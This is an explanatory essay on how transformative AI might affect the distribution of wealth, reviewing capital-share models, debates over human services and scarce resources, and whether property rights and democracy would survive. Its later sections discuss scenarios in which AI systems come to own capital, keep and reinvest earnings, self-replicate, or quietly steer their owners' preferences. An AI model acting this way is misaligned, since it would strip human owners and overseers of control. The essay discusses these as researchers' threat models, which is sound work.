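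Shares of wealth would not freeze if some people persistently saved more or earned higher returns than others, and luck could make fortunes diverge even without such differences. But a small difference in growth rates takes a long time to change shares much. If a group owns 30 percent of all wealth and its wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it would own only 33 percent after 30 years. Fixed shares are therefore a fair approximation over a generation if people behave very similarly, but not over centuries.

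### Would it matter if everyone were rich?

Alexander has since argued that well-off people shouldn't spend these years trying to escape a "permanent underclass," a popular worry in Silicon Valley. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. He jokes that the worst case under rule by oligarchs is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

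*Open Thread 415* (2026) calculates that if the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in stocks would become $2.5 million. People without savings could then stay as well off as they are now if charities and governments redistributed 1 percent of all wealth, or 0.0001 percent after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

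The example about stocks assumes that an ordinary portfolio keeps up with the economy, but it might not if young private companies captured much of the growth. The point about redistribution is stronger, because 1 percent of an economy 100 times as large would equal today's entire economy. L Rudolf L had already accepted that there would be plenty for everyone. He calculated that after American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

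He doubted that people without economic power could count on such generosity. A commenter under Rudolf's essay sided with him against Alexander, arguing that rich people's altruism toward distant strangers depends on culture, which superhuman AI could change unpredictably. The rich can more easily grant a transfer that costs them almost nothing, but the recipients still have no way to insist on it.

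In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander concedes that coups and oligarchy are serious concerns, though he sees them as threats to freedom and democracy more than to anyone's standard of living. He also warns that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before growth arrives, and that permanently having less than one's neighbor "might grate."

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how each American in the scenario receives a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. In an epilogue, people divide up the galaxies, and those who were rich before AGI get far more of them than everyone else.

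*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that everyone in this future would be rich by today's standards, but objects that people with more resources could live longer. People who soon tire of more luxury might still want to keep living, and the energy they own would limit how long they could. The owner of one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as the owner of 1,000.

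Commenters on Rudolf's essay had argued over the same point. One asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one, and another answered that the owner of a whole planet could live twice as long. A third expected money to buy intelligence, health and energy, so that the rich would become more capable as well as richer. If so, a guaranteed income would leave an important inequality in place. The argument about lifespan, however, matters only to people who would value their billionth year about as much as their first.

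The belief that shares of wealth will freeze when AGI arrives could also do harm before then. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people who expect to keep whatever they hold at that moment have good reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

The post suggests giving everyone a share of space that they can't sell, lease or borrow against. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, but most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. Another suggestion is to hand out only the nearest 1,000 light-years at first and the rest in later rounds, so that wealth at the time of AGI would not determine all later ownership. When a commenter objected that people could clone themselves to claim more, the writer suggested counting all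 of a person's clones as one claimant.

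## The case that market forces would stop short of the extreme

Albrecht argued in January 2026, in reply to Trammell and Patel, that capital might stop accumulating well before its owners collected nearly all of the economy's income. He accepts that AI could make it easy to replace labor with capital and that capital's share of income would then rise, but he doubts it would reach 100 percent. He treats this share as a stand-in for inequality, which he calls a big assumption that he would like to drop.

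### Supply and demand for capital

In Albrecht's model, firms rent machines from savers. Firms will pay a high rent for one more machine while machines are scarce, but each additional machine adds less value for consumers, so the rent falls as the stock grows. The trillionth computer chip may work as well as the first, but people will pay less for what it does.

Savers, for their part, buy machines only if the return makes up for putting off their own consumption. Albrecht puts this impatience at 3 to 5 percent a year. The rent must also cover depreciation. In the long run, he assumes, savers will supply any amount of capital if they get that return and none if they get less. The stock of machines therefore keeps growing as long as

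rent ÷ price of a machine > depreciation + impatience

and stops growing when the two sides are equal.

Albrecht derives three scenarios from this. In Scenario A, which describes the past, machines need workers, rents fall steeply and the capital share settles at around 30 to 40 percent. In Scenario B, machines replace workers easily, but rents still fall far enough for accumulation to stop, perhaps with a capital share of 50 to 70 percent. In Scenario C, the rent on the next machine stays above the hurdle however many machines there are, so capital grows forever and labor's share shrinks toward zero. Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go straight to Scenario C. He thinks that even an economy heading there would spend a long time in conditions like Scenario B's, where people still earn wages and training them is still worthwhile.

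In the table's small economy of 100 workers, machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return on top of that, so a machine's yearly rent must reach 8 percent of its price. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the rent falls as the number of machines grows, but never below $9,000.

| Scenario | Elasticity | Price of a machine | Rent needed | Machines when growth stops | Pay per worker | Capital share |
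|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $200,000 | $16,000 | 153 | $87,100 | 22% |
| B | 2 | $200,000 | $16,000 | 900 | $112,000 | 56% |
| B | 2 | $150,000 | $12,000 | 4,900 | $196,000 | 75% |
| B | 2 | $120,000 | $9,600 | 122,500 | $784,000 | 94% |
| C | 2 | $100,000 | $8,000 | no limit | no limit | approaches 100% |

Albrecht calls a labor share of zero a knife-edge, meaning that it requires conditions to be exactly right. But in this example, any machine price below $112,500 leads to Scenario C. An economy can also come very close to the extreme without reaching it, as the row with a capital share of 94 percent shows.

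Trammell and Patel often mention robots that build robots, and Albrecht points out that this could mean four things. Robots might run and repair themselves, so that new machines would not need new workers. They might mine their own materials and generate their own power, which would ease other shortages. Either change would keep rents high. Robots might also make machines cheaper to build, or capital might become easier to move to wherever returns are highest. In either case, savers would supply more capital. All four changes make a larger capital stock likely, but Albrecht argues that growth would be endless only if their effects were strong enough, which is a quantitative question.

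He sets aside the case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes, saying labor would then be worthless however much capital there was. But in the small economy, wages in that case stay at $70,000, and labor's share shrinks only because the number of machines grows. Each machine keeps earning $30,000, so investors who require an 8 percent return would keep buying machines at any price below $375,000. Full automation is much closer to this case than to an elasticity of 2. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar objection, asking why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labor in a world where it has already done so.

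### Would obsolescence stop accumulation?

Albrecht expects a limit mainly because the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes older machines obsolete. Physical wear might reduce an AI chip's value by 5 percent a year, and the arrival of better chips could reduce it by another 20 to 30 percent. He settles on 30 percent for total depreciation and adds 3 percent for impatience, so a machine would have to earn 33 percent of its value a year to be worth buying. The owner of a $100,000 machine would need $33,000 a year in rent, of which $30,000 replaces the lost value and $3,000 is the reward for waiting. If wear were the only source of depreciation, $8,000 would be enough. For capital to grow without limit, each new machine would have to earn at least 33 percent a year, no matter how many already existed.

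But the 33 percent applies to a price that keeps falling, because new machines make old ones obsolete by being cheaper or by doing more for the same money. Suppose a machine's price starts at $200,000 and falls by 25 percent a year. Adding 5 percent for wear and 3 percent for impatience gives Albrecht's hurdle of 33 percent. At first a machine must earn $66,000 a year, far more than the small economy can pay. A year later the required rent is $49,500, and after seven years it is about $8,800. With an elasticity of 2, the small economy can pay that much for any number of machines, so from then on nothing stops accumulation. Obsolescence delays accumulation because it gives savers a reason to wait for cheaper machines.

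If progress ended, machines would stop losing value to obsolescence. Suppose prices fell for three years and then held steady, with a machine costing about $84,000. The return needed to justify buying one would drop back to 8 percent, or $6,750 a year, and capital could again grow without limit.

Obsolescence also differs from wear because it doesn't reduce how much a machine can produce. A chip that loses a quarter of its resale value because a better one comes out can still do as many calculations as before. Its owner is poorer, but the economy has no less computing power unless someone scraps the chip early.

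The history of computing fits this. Under Moore's law, the price of computing power halves about every 18 months, a fall of 37 percent a year, which is even faster than in Albrecht's example. Yet the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, as Patel said in the June 2026 conversation with Imas and Trammell.

There is a better argument for a limit in the same history. Patel also cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell described what he called a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. If the value of each machine's work falls as quickly as the machines multiply, their owners' share of income won't rise. In the same conversation, Trammell imagined a robot that could turn into 100 robots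 within a year. The owner would have many more robots, but if the price of robots collapsed in the meantime, they might be able to buy little more of anything else.

Old AI hardware may not lose value as fast as Albrecht supposes. According to Patel, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. He attributes this to smarter AI models making each chip more useful. Had the rent fallen by 25 percent a year, it would have dropped to 42 percent of its old level. This is only one chip during an investment boom, so it can't settle what happens in the long run.

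Albrecht says he responded to "one tiny part" of Trammell and Patel's essay and has "no idea" what would happen to income shares if AI could do everything people can.

### Would human services keep their share?

If machines could make almost anything, the value of their output would depend on what else people wanted. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to want human involvement. He starts with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and spending moved to factory goods and then to services. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated in a 2021 study that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for most of the rest.

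Imas expects AI to make other products cheaper, as tractors did with food. Spending would then move to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value comes from a person having provided it. This sector includes much more than art and live performance. For example, an AI might handle a doctor's insurance forms and phone calls, while patients paid extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them.

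People could also stop wanting more human services, but Imas thinks this would take much longer because people want things that others can't have. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some other randomly chosen participants would have no chance to get it. In his study of art prints with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy raised the value of human work by 44 percent and of AI work by 21 percent, a weaker contrast than the one Imas described to Patel.

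As evidence, Imas cites the coffee chain Starbucks, which tried running its shops with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. He also cites American spending data for 2022. The richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for categories such as dining out, entertainment and education. By his count, relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

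These figures don't show how much people would pay for the human part alone. Parents who pay for a good school today have no equally good machine-run school to choose instead. Imas told Patel that to measure this, economists would need to offer consumers the same service with and without a human at each step.

Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that his point about new inventions also applies to comparisons of rich and poor people living at the same time. The rich have probably always spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have, yet performers receive almost none of total spending today, when the world is much richer. Studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be little help in predicting how an American with $40,000 a year spends money in 2026.

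This is a strong reply about performers, but Imas's category also includes nurses, teachers and therapists, whose work has become a bigger part of rich economies. Those jobs grew while machines couldn't do them, so their growth doesn't show whether people preferred human care or simply had no alternative. Imas allows that labor's share may shrink and claims only that it would remain substantial. Some spending on human work would probably survive full automation, but it is much less likely to keep pace with everything machines could offer.

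Restrepo (2025) finds that labor's share of income would go to zero even if some work were reserved for people. His model separates bottleneck tasks, which are essential for growth, from supplementary ones, which are not. Once machines do all the bottleneck tasks, output grows with computing power, and the remaining human work accounts for a shrinking part of it. Labor would keep a substantial share in the long run only if no amount of other goods could make up for a lack of human services.

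The AI policy researcher Séb Krier gives a different reason to keep hiring people. A person still has something to contribute as long as they and an AI system together do even slightly better than the system alone. Albrecht notes that Krier, too, regards a labor share of zero as a knife-edge case. Krier thinks human work would become obsolete only if machines were so much better that people got in their way, computing power was abundant, no other bottlenecks remained and nobody wanted human services. He also expects people to keep finding new problems to solve, though these create jobs only where people can still help. But he expects people and AI to work together like this for only about 10 to 20 years, so his argument supports a long transition more than a permanent limit.

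Krier also warns, in a passage Zvi quotes, that forecasts about the far future rest on many assumptions. If a forecast needs five independent things to be true and each is 80 percent likely, it has only a 33 percent chance of being right. This counts against confident predictions of Scenario C, and also against confident predictions that human services will hold their share forever.

### Land, energy and other scarce things

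Machines need space, materials and power, and any of these could become the new bottleneck. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck for most of history, when human workers were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labor the scarce input, and AI may end that scarcity. If land or energy became scarce enough, the income from renting out one more machine would fall below the return savers required, and accumulation would stop as Albrecht describes.

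Workers would gain little from that, because income would shift from owners of machines to owners of land and energy. Land is a form of capital, so labor's share could still fall to zero. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb much income and argues only that human labor would remain one of several scarce things.

Natural resources and human entertainment now account for very little of the economy. According to figures in Trammell's essay on labor as a luxury, mining makes up 1.2 percent of American output and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1 percent, with less than 0.6 percent going to wages in that sector. He lists many other things that could stay scarce without employing anyone, including natural beaches, historical artifacts, clear flight paths for private jets and patented products.

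Demand for some machine-made goods might never run out because their buyers compete with one another. If two rival countries each have 1,000 military robots and both double their forces, neither is safer, and each would still value a 10 percent larger force about as much as before. But 10 percent now means 200 robots instead of 100, so each robot is worth roughly half as much. With twice as many robots at half the value, spending on them stays constant as a share of the economy. Trammell treats this as the natural central case. The same could happen with cybersecurity, lawsuits and marketing. The share could even rise in a war that the larger force was almost sure to win. Labor's share would approach zero if even one such use of capital came to dominate spending.

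### High wages and concentrated ownership

Even if Albrecht is right and the small economy stops at 900 machines with a capital share of 56 percent, one of the 100 workers could own every machine. The other 99 would each earn $112,000, 60 percent more than at the start, but own no capital. After depreciation, the machines would bring their owner $5.4 million a year, about a third of the economy's net income. Labor's share limits how much of the income one owner can receive, but not how much of the capital that person can own.

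Albrecht's model would lead to the extreme if savers differed slightly in patience. He assumes that everyone requires the same return. If a few people would accept 3 percent a year after depreciation while the rest wanted 4, the patient savers would keep adding machines until the return fell to 3 percent. The others would then rather spend their capital than keep it, so they would gradually sell their machines to the patient savers, who would end up with all 900. In reality, people also save for retirement and emergencies, so workers would hold on to some capital. But supply and demand for capital would not prevent their share from becoming very small.

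Wealth could concentrate more slowly if people had enough of everything that machines make. Imas argued in the conversation that the return on new capital would then fall, giving the rich less reason to invest and more reason to spend. Their spending on human services would become other people's wages. So far, the largest fortunes have mostly stayed invested. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial-arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in shares of Meta, which builds data centers.

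Wages would still let people who started with nothing buy capital. But high wages alone have not been enough to spread ownership in the United States, where the top 1 percent's share of wealth has risen since 1989 while workers have continued to receive most of the country's income.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) writes that workers' share of American income was falling fast even before the AI boom. He expects it to fall faster now, because data centers need a lot of capital and employ very few people. But he calls a model with just two classes, workers and capitalists, "much too simplistic," because people within each class differ so much. Imas told Patel that the decline may not be real, citing a paper by Atkinson that finds no fall in labor's share when the accounting rules stay the same over time. If that paper is right, American wealth became more concentrated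 without any fall in workers' share of income.

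## The case that private property or democracy would fail first

The forecasts so far differ on whether fortunes will diverge, keep their proportions or level off, but they all assume that people own the machines and that somebody enforces their claims. Zvi raised this objection to Trammell and Patel's scenario. He pointed out that it also assumes that humanity survives and that a human government can still collect the tax on capital offered as the remedy.

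Zvi notes that an essay calling for heavy taxes on wealth can't also treat property claims as permanent. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks humans would more likely lose control of such capable AI. If abundance did arrive peacefully, he thinks people's understanding of property would change considerably.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit criticizes economists for taking property rights as given. Ownership is often just a record in a state's or company's database. That record matters only while a state has the force to back it up, can identify violators, and is willing to enforce it neutrally. Despotic and colonial regimes have often been unwilling to do so. Predicting who will own the machines therefore depends partly on predicting who will control the state.

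### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that humans could lose nearly all of their share of wealth even if the law kept protecting property. He compares them to Europe's landowners, a small class that held most of the capital and ran politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries without a revolution, even though they had seemed well placed to profit from the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed.

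Millidge's first explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned more than farmland and could expand much further, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. Landowners would have struggled to buy a share of every new industry, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which grew by reinvesting their own profits and needed little outside money. Patel thinks index funds let heirs keep up with the economy, but Millidge objects that these funds mainly track today's large companies and would miss much of the growth in new ones.

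Landowners also knew less about factories than about farms. A feudal landlord knew roughly what each field would yield and could charge nearly all the surplus as rent. He couldn't tell what a factory on the same ground would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Human investors would have the same difficulty estimating what AI agents could earn in unfamiliar industries, so the agents could keep some of the gains and reinvest them.

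Even small losses to newcomers compound. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round of growth, they keep 0.99^n of it after n rounds, or about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents have usually captured less than half of the value in each round. If they captured exactly half, they would have less than 1 percent of their original share after seven rounds.

This calculation assumes that no wealth flows back to the original owners. If the newcomers also passed back 1 percent of their wealth each round, through taxes for example, the original owners' share would settle at 50 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would settle at about 9 percent. A leak takes the human share to zero only if humans can't tax the new owners or sell them anything.

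Humans might lose control of companies before they lose ownership. Managers already know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster and work in industries their investors don't understand.

He doesn't predict poverty, because people could become much richer even as their share of the economy shrank. Similarly, a modestly rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He also expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power, perhaps with a generous welfare state.

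Readers of the essay disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average includes the families who kept their titles but leaves out those who lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. Nobody had figures on how a typical landowning family fared, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Another reader raised a more important difficulty. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, each human would be like an aristocrat who owned a share of the capital and had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching him. Newcomers would have no advantage in skill or knowledge. Industrialists of the past could get rich at the landowners' expense because they were people, free to keep what they earned, whereas Trammell and Patel assume that the entrepreneurs of the future will be property.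 To refute them, Millidge would have to show that AI agents will keep their earnings, and Trammell and Patel would have to show that AI systems will go on serving owners who can no longer follow what the systems are doing.

### Could AI systems own the capital?

Kulveit raises three objections in a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and the first is Millidge's argument. Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, so today's investors wouldn't leave galaxies to their descendants.

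The law doesn't currently let AI systems own property. Zvi argues that they would find it hard to do business without property rights, but that if they had those rights they would end up with all the capital, even if nobody took anything from humans. Some people want to grant these rights to give AI systems a stake in the legal system. Zvi replies that AI owners could later agree to take human property while respecting one another's, just as property has often been taken from groups that were rich but had little power.

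The first half of this dilemma seems weaker than the second. An AI system can buy and sell on behalf of a person or company without owning anything, as the agents in Anthropic's office marketplace did. Governments could therefore ban AI systems from owning property and still have an automated economy, if they could enforce the ban.

Banning AI systems from owning property wouldn't stop them from influencing the people who do. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. A billionaire might approve every investment and yet want only what an AI adviser had led him to want. Official statistics would list him as the owner, and economists who took his preferences as given would miss the change. Kulveit suggests that adults might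 need legal protection from some kinds of influence, as children do now, but isn't sure this would work.

People also disagree about whether anyone would build AI systems with goals of their own. Millidge sees little direct profit in it, since customers want systems that obey them. He thinks such systems would more likely come from mistakes, malicious people, or companies gradually granting more autonomy. A reader answered that companies will build them because an agent able to pursue long-term goals is worth more, just as an employee is. But an employee can pursue long-term goals for an employer, while the danger Millidge describes requires agents that work for themselves. He would prevent it by not letting AI populations copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

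### Why elites shared power

Even perfectly obedient AI systems would have to obey particular people. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel applies a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain the spread of democracy by what elites stood to lose by accepting or resisting it.

In farming societies, voters could demand that the state break up large estates, which were easy to divide. Factories are harder to divide without ruining them, and their owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from public schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing to share power had also become more dangerous, because workers could strike, crowds could gather in cities, and governments needed large armies of ordinary men. The British prime minister Earl Grey reportedly said he wanted electoral reform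 "to prevent the necessity of revolution," according to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last.

Full automation would reverse most of this. Nobody would need to fear a strike or a refusal to serve in the army, and machines might put down protests. The rich would also have more to lose from elections, because most voters would live on welfare payments and could vote for larger ones without much harm to production.

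Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialization and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. If he had to bet, he would bet that democracy will decline, partly because nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, while democracy has been spreading for only about 200. He warns that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm, and that this one can't explain many individual cases and largely leaves out culture.

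Von Knebel finds more support for the idea that governments traded votes for soldiers than for other parts of the story. Most European laws that introduced universal suffrage came around major wars. The argument from education is weaker, because the benefits of schooling took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little to gain from it. The evidence on armed revolt is also weak, since countries where many citizens have guns are not noticeably more democratic. Modern democracy is also so recent that researchers have few cases to compare.

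Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument furthest, though he presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Feudal lords had obligations to the peasants, stewards and blacksmiths they needed. In his scenario, the owner of an automated estate would need none of these people, so the elite would have no material reason to pay for a basic income or keep public schools and hospitals open.

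The state might also run short of money. Income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed support. In Carvalho's example, a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays for groceries and cleaners, so taxes on wages, profits and sales raise nothing from it. A tax on the value of the factory would still raise money, but only if the state could make the family pay it.

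Carvalho also cites evidence that AI makes repression easier. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This supports the claim that AI can help an autocracy keep power, but it doesn't show that AI can bring down an established democracy.

### Could people keep power without being needed?

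Trammell and Patel think redistribution would get easier while democracy lasted. The state would no longer have to encourage work and enterprise by letting people keep most of what they earn. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Garfinkel cites much the same facts as reasons for the rich to fight democracy harder. Both could well happen, and the result would then depend on whether the rich could stop a majority that wanted to tax them. They can already spend heavily on elections, but a private or state army of robots would be a far greater advantage.

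Acemoglu and Robinson's account implies that people who aren't needed for production lose their power. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from being "sufficient for destruction," and AI might spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They hope for something much milder that would still force the powerful to give everyone a say, perhaps some direct control over machines, much as people turned to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit. They see no hope in trying to keep human labor essential, because higher wages would make replacing workers more profitable.

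Kulveit objects to relying on the power to destroy for two reasons. A virus threatens people but does little to a state that runs on machines, and if ordinary people could blackmail the state, it would have a reason to confine them or reduce their numbers. The weak link between armed citizens and democracy also weakens Trammell and Patel's argument here. They would need to describe a threat that worked against whoever commanded the machines and that those commanders couldn't remove.

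*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) offers a reply that doesn't involve threats. Every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor has little market value, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich citizens keep paying partly because each one's taxes fund the courts that make the others pay. In principle, this arrangement could continue even if nobody's labor were worth much. Trammell and Ho admit that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

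Existing transfers show that people can get support without being productive. But pensioners vote, most of them worked for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Foreign aid may be a closer comparison, since its recipients can't vote in the donor country, and rich countries spend far less on it than on pensions.

Oil states offer another comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse" as a possible repeat of the resource curse, in which states that can get rich without their people's work tend to become less democratic. Von Knebel reports that democracies dependent on oil are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. The Gulf monarchies provide generous services without giving citizens much say, and he suspects that automated autocracies of this kind could be the most stable because they would also be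 popular. But Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

Norway's example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a country has a large income that owes little to most people's work. But Norway's government still needs human soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order. Kulveit expects states to stop depending on these people at about the same time as they stop depending on workers. Anyone who expects democracy to survive would have to explain what could restrain a government after that. The case that democracy would fail requires evidence that established democracies last because elites need the population, not only that this need helped to create them.

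If a small group took control, Zvi would expect it to share some of the wealth but keep the power, and not to try to stop the Gini coefficient from approaching 1. Most people might then own almost nothing but live well on what the group chose to give them.

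## What formal models of full automation find

Economists' models of automation mostly leave politics out. They assume that owners keep their property and that tax revenue goes where the modeler assigns it. The models can show which assumptions lead to capital dominance and which spread or concentrate ownership.

Formal models of full automation agree on the direction of change. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed growth models and concluded that if machines could reproduce themselves, growth would rise dramatically and labor's share of income would fall. How far labor's share falls depends largely on how fast automation proceeds compared with saving.

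### Wages can collapse before machines do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as many small tasks that complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the others. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of difficulty that rises over time.

Suppose an economy has ten machines for each worker, and a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can handle. If workers and machines were spread evenly across all tasks, machines would do 10/11 of the work, or 91 percent. As long as machines can handle less than 91 percent of tasks, workers are the scarce input and earn more than machines. Beyond that point, some workers have to compete with machines, and the wage drops to what one machine earns, even though some tasks still need a person. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this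 case, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by roughly 85 percent.

With 100 machines per worker, the threshold would be 99 percent. Heavy saving by the owners of capital therefore protects wages for a while, because it keeps labor scarce. This protection ends when machines can do every task. The wage then equals the output of one machine, regardless of how many there are, and labor's share shrinks toward zero as machines are added. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage ends up at a little over a third of its starting level.

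What happens to wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh think they might, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. In that case, full automation arrives at a definite date, and no amount of saving prevents wages from falling. If there is always a harder task left, automation never becomes complete, and wages depend on how fast it advances.

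### How fast automation would have to be

Korinek and Suh measure speed by how quickly the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks. In the table, this fraction falls at a constant yearly rate but never reaches zero. The figures follow from their formulas and the parameters they chose, including an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

| Yearly fall in tasks that need people | Time for them to halve | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor's eventual share |
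|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 6 years | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 3 years | 18% | 0% | 0% |

There are two thresholds. Below 9 percent a year, wages keep pace with output and labor keeps a constant share. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow forever, but output grows faster, so capital comes to dominate while workers get richer. Above 18 percent, wages drop to what a machine earns and stay there. (Korinek and Suh's text gives labor's eventual share in the middle range as one, but their growth rates imply zero.)

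The upper threshold is the rate at which an economy run by machines would grow:

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ θ

θ measures how strongly people dislike postponing consumption. Korinek and Suh assume that machines produce half their own value each year and lose 10 percent to depreciation, and that their owners have an impatience of 4 percent and a θ of 2. Subtracting depreciation and impatience from the 50 percent output leaves 36 percent, and dividing by θ gives 18 percent. The lower threshold is 18 percent multiplied by one minus the elasticity between tasks.

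Less productive machines lower both thresholds, because capital then accumulates more slowly and automation can more easily proceed faster than it. If machines produced only 20 percent of their value each year, the lower threshold would be 1.5 percent. Korinek and Suh chose their 1 percent scenario to resemble the past century, so the historical pace of automation is below the threshold in either case, but how far below depends on how productive machines are.

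The labor shares in the table also assume that people always save 56 percent of output, which is the best rate for an economy growing by 18 percent a year. If they instead saved at the best rate for 2 percent growth, the labor share in the first row would settle at about 40 percent. The thresholds would stay the same.

Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that both works and owns the machines, so it can't show which people would own them. If some people could hold capital at a lower cost than others, they would gradually buy up the machines, as the most patient savers did in the small economy.

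Workers could therefore own very little even if automation proceeds at a speed that lets them keep much of the economy's income as wages.

If resources are scarce, there may be no speed of automation slow enough to keep wages from falling. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource such as minerals, whose supply can't grow and whose owners receive 10 percent of income. Returns on machines then fall as machines accumulate, so saving eventually stops, and automation at any speed outpaces the accumulation of machines. Even when automation advances by 1 percent a year, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25.

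Accumulation then has an upper limit, as Albrecht argued, but it can be very high. With one unit of minerals per worker and Korinek and Suh's other parameters, saving stops at about 118,000 machines per worker. Wages make up less than a thousandth of 1 percent of income, and the rest goes to the owners of machines and minerals.

Wages can recover after their collapse if AI also automates research, because each machine and each worker may produce ever more. Korinek and Suh find that growth could then keep accelerating until some scarce resource slowed it. Labor's share of income would still fall, so this is a reason to expect high living standards but not equal ownership.

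### Slowing automation or sharing the income

A government could try to keep automation below the threshold. Korinek and Suh model a government that cares only about wage growth, in a scenario where machines could otherwise do everything within 20 years. It would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but it would eventually produce almost nothing compared with what full automation would have allowed.

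That is a strong argument for redistribution. If the slowed economy produces 1 percent as much as the automated one, a transfer of 1 percent of the automated economy's income would equal everything people in the slowed economy earn from work and capital combined.

A tax on capital income might even prevent capital dominance without collecting anything. In some cases, whether capital becomes dominant could depend on how much owners expect one another to invest. A tax due only if capital became dominant could then discourage that outcome enough to prevent it, and nobody would owe the tax. Deposit insurance works similarly, because savers who know their money is safe don't rush to withdraw it, and the insurer may never have to pay. If automation were fast enough to make capital dominance the only possible outcome, the tax would have to raise revenue.

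Heavy taxes on capital could slow growth substantially, which the 1 percent example does not show. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, machines earn 40 percent a year after depreciation. If the state took a quarter of that and paid it out for people to spend, owners would save less, and growth would fall from 18 to 13 percent a year. After 20 years the economy would be 37 percent of the size it would have reached without the tax. The state could avoid much of this loss by investing some of the revenue.

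The argument for redistribution also assumes that the state will still be able to collect the tax and willing to share the revenue. A threatened tax works only if owners believe it will be imposed. They would have most reason to doubt this when capital earns nearly all income and its owners can spend heavily on politics, which is the situation the tax is meant for. Slowing automation keeps workers necessary, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that much of workers' political power comes from being necessary. The economic case for redistribution over delay is strong in these models, but they include no mechanism that would make a government keep paying.

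### From capital's share to its owners

If capital came to dominate, its owners could be few or many. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) uses random losses of wealth to link capital's dominance to how widely it is owned. In the paper's simplest model, all households are equally patient and earn the same return, but occasionally a household loses its entire fortune and has to start again with only its wages.

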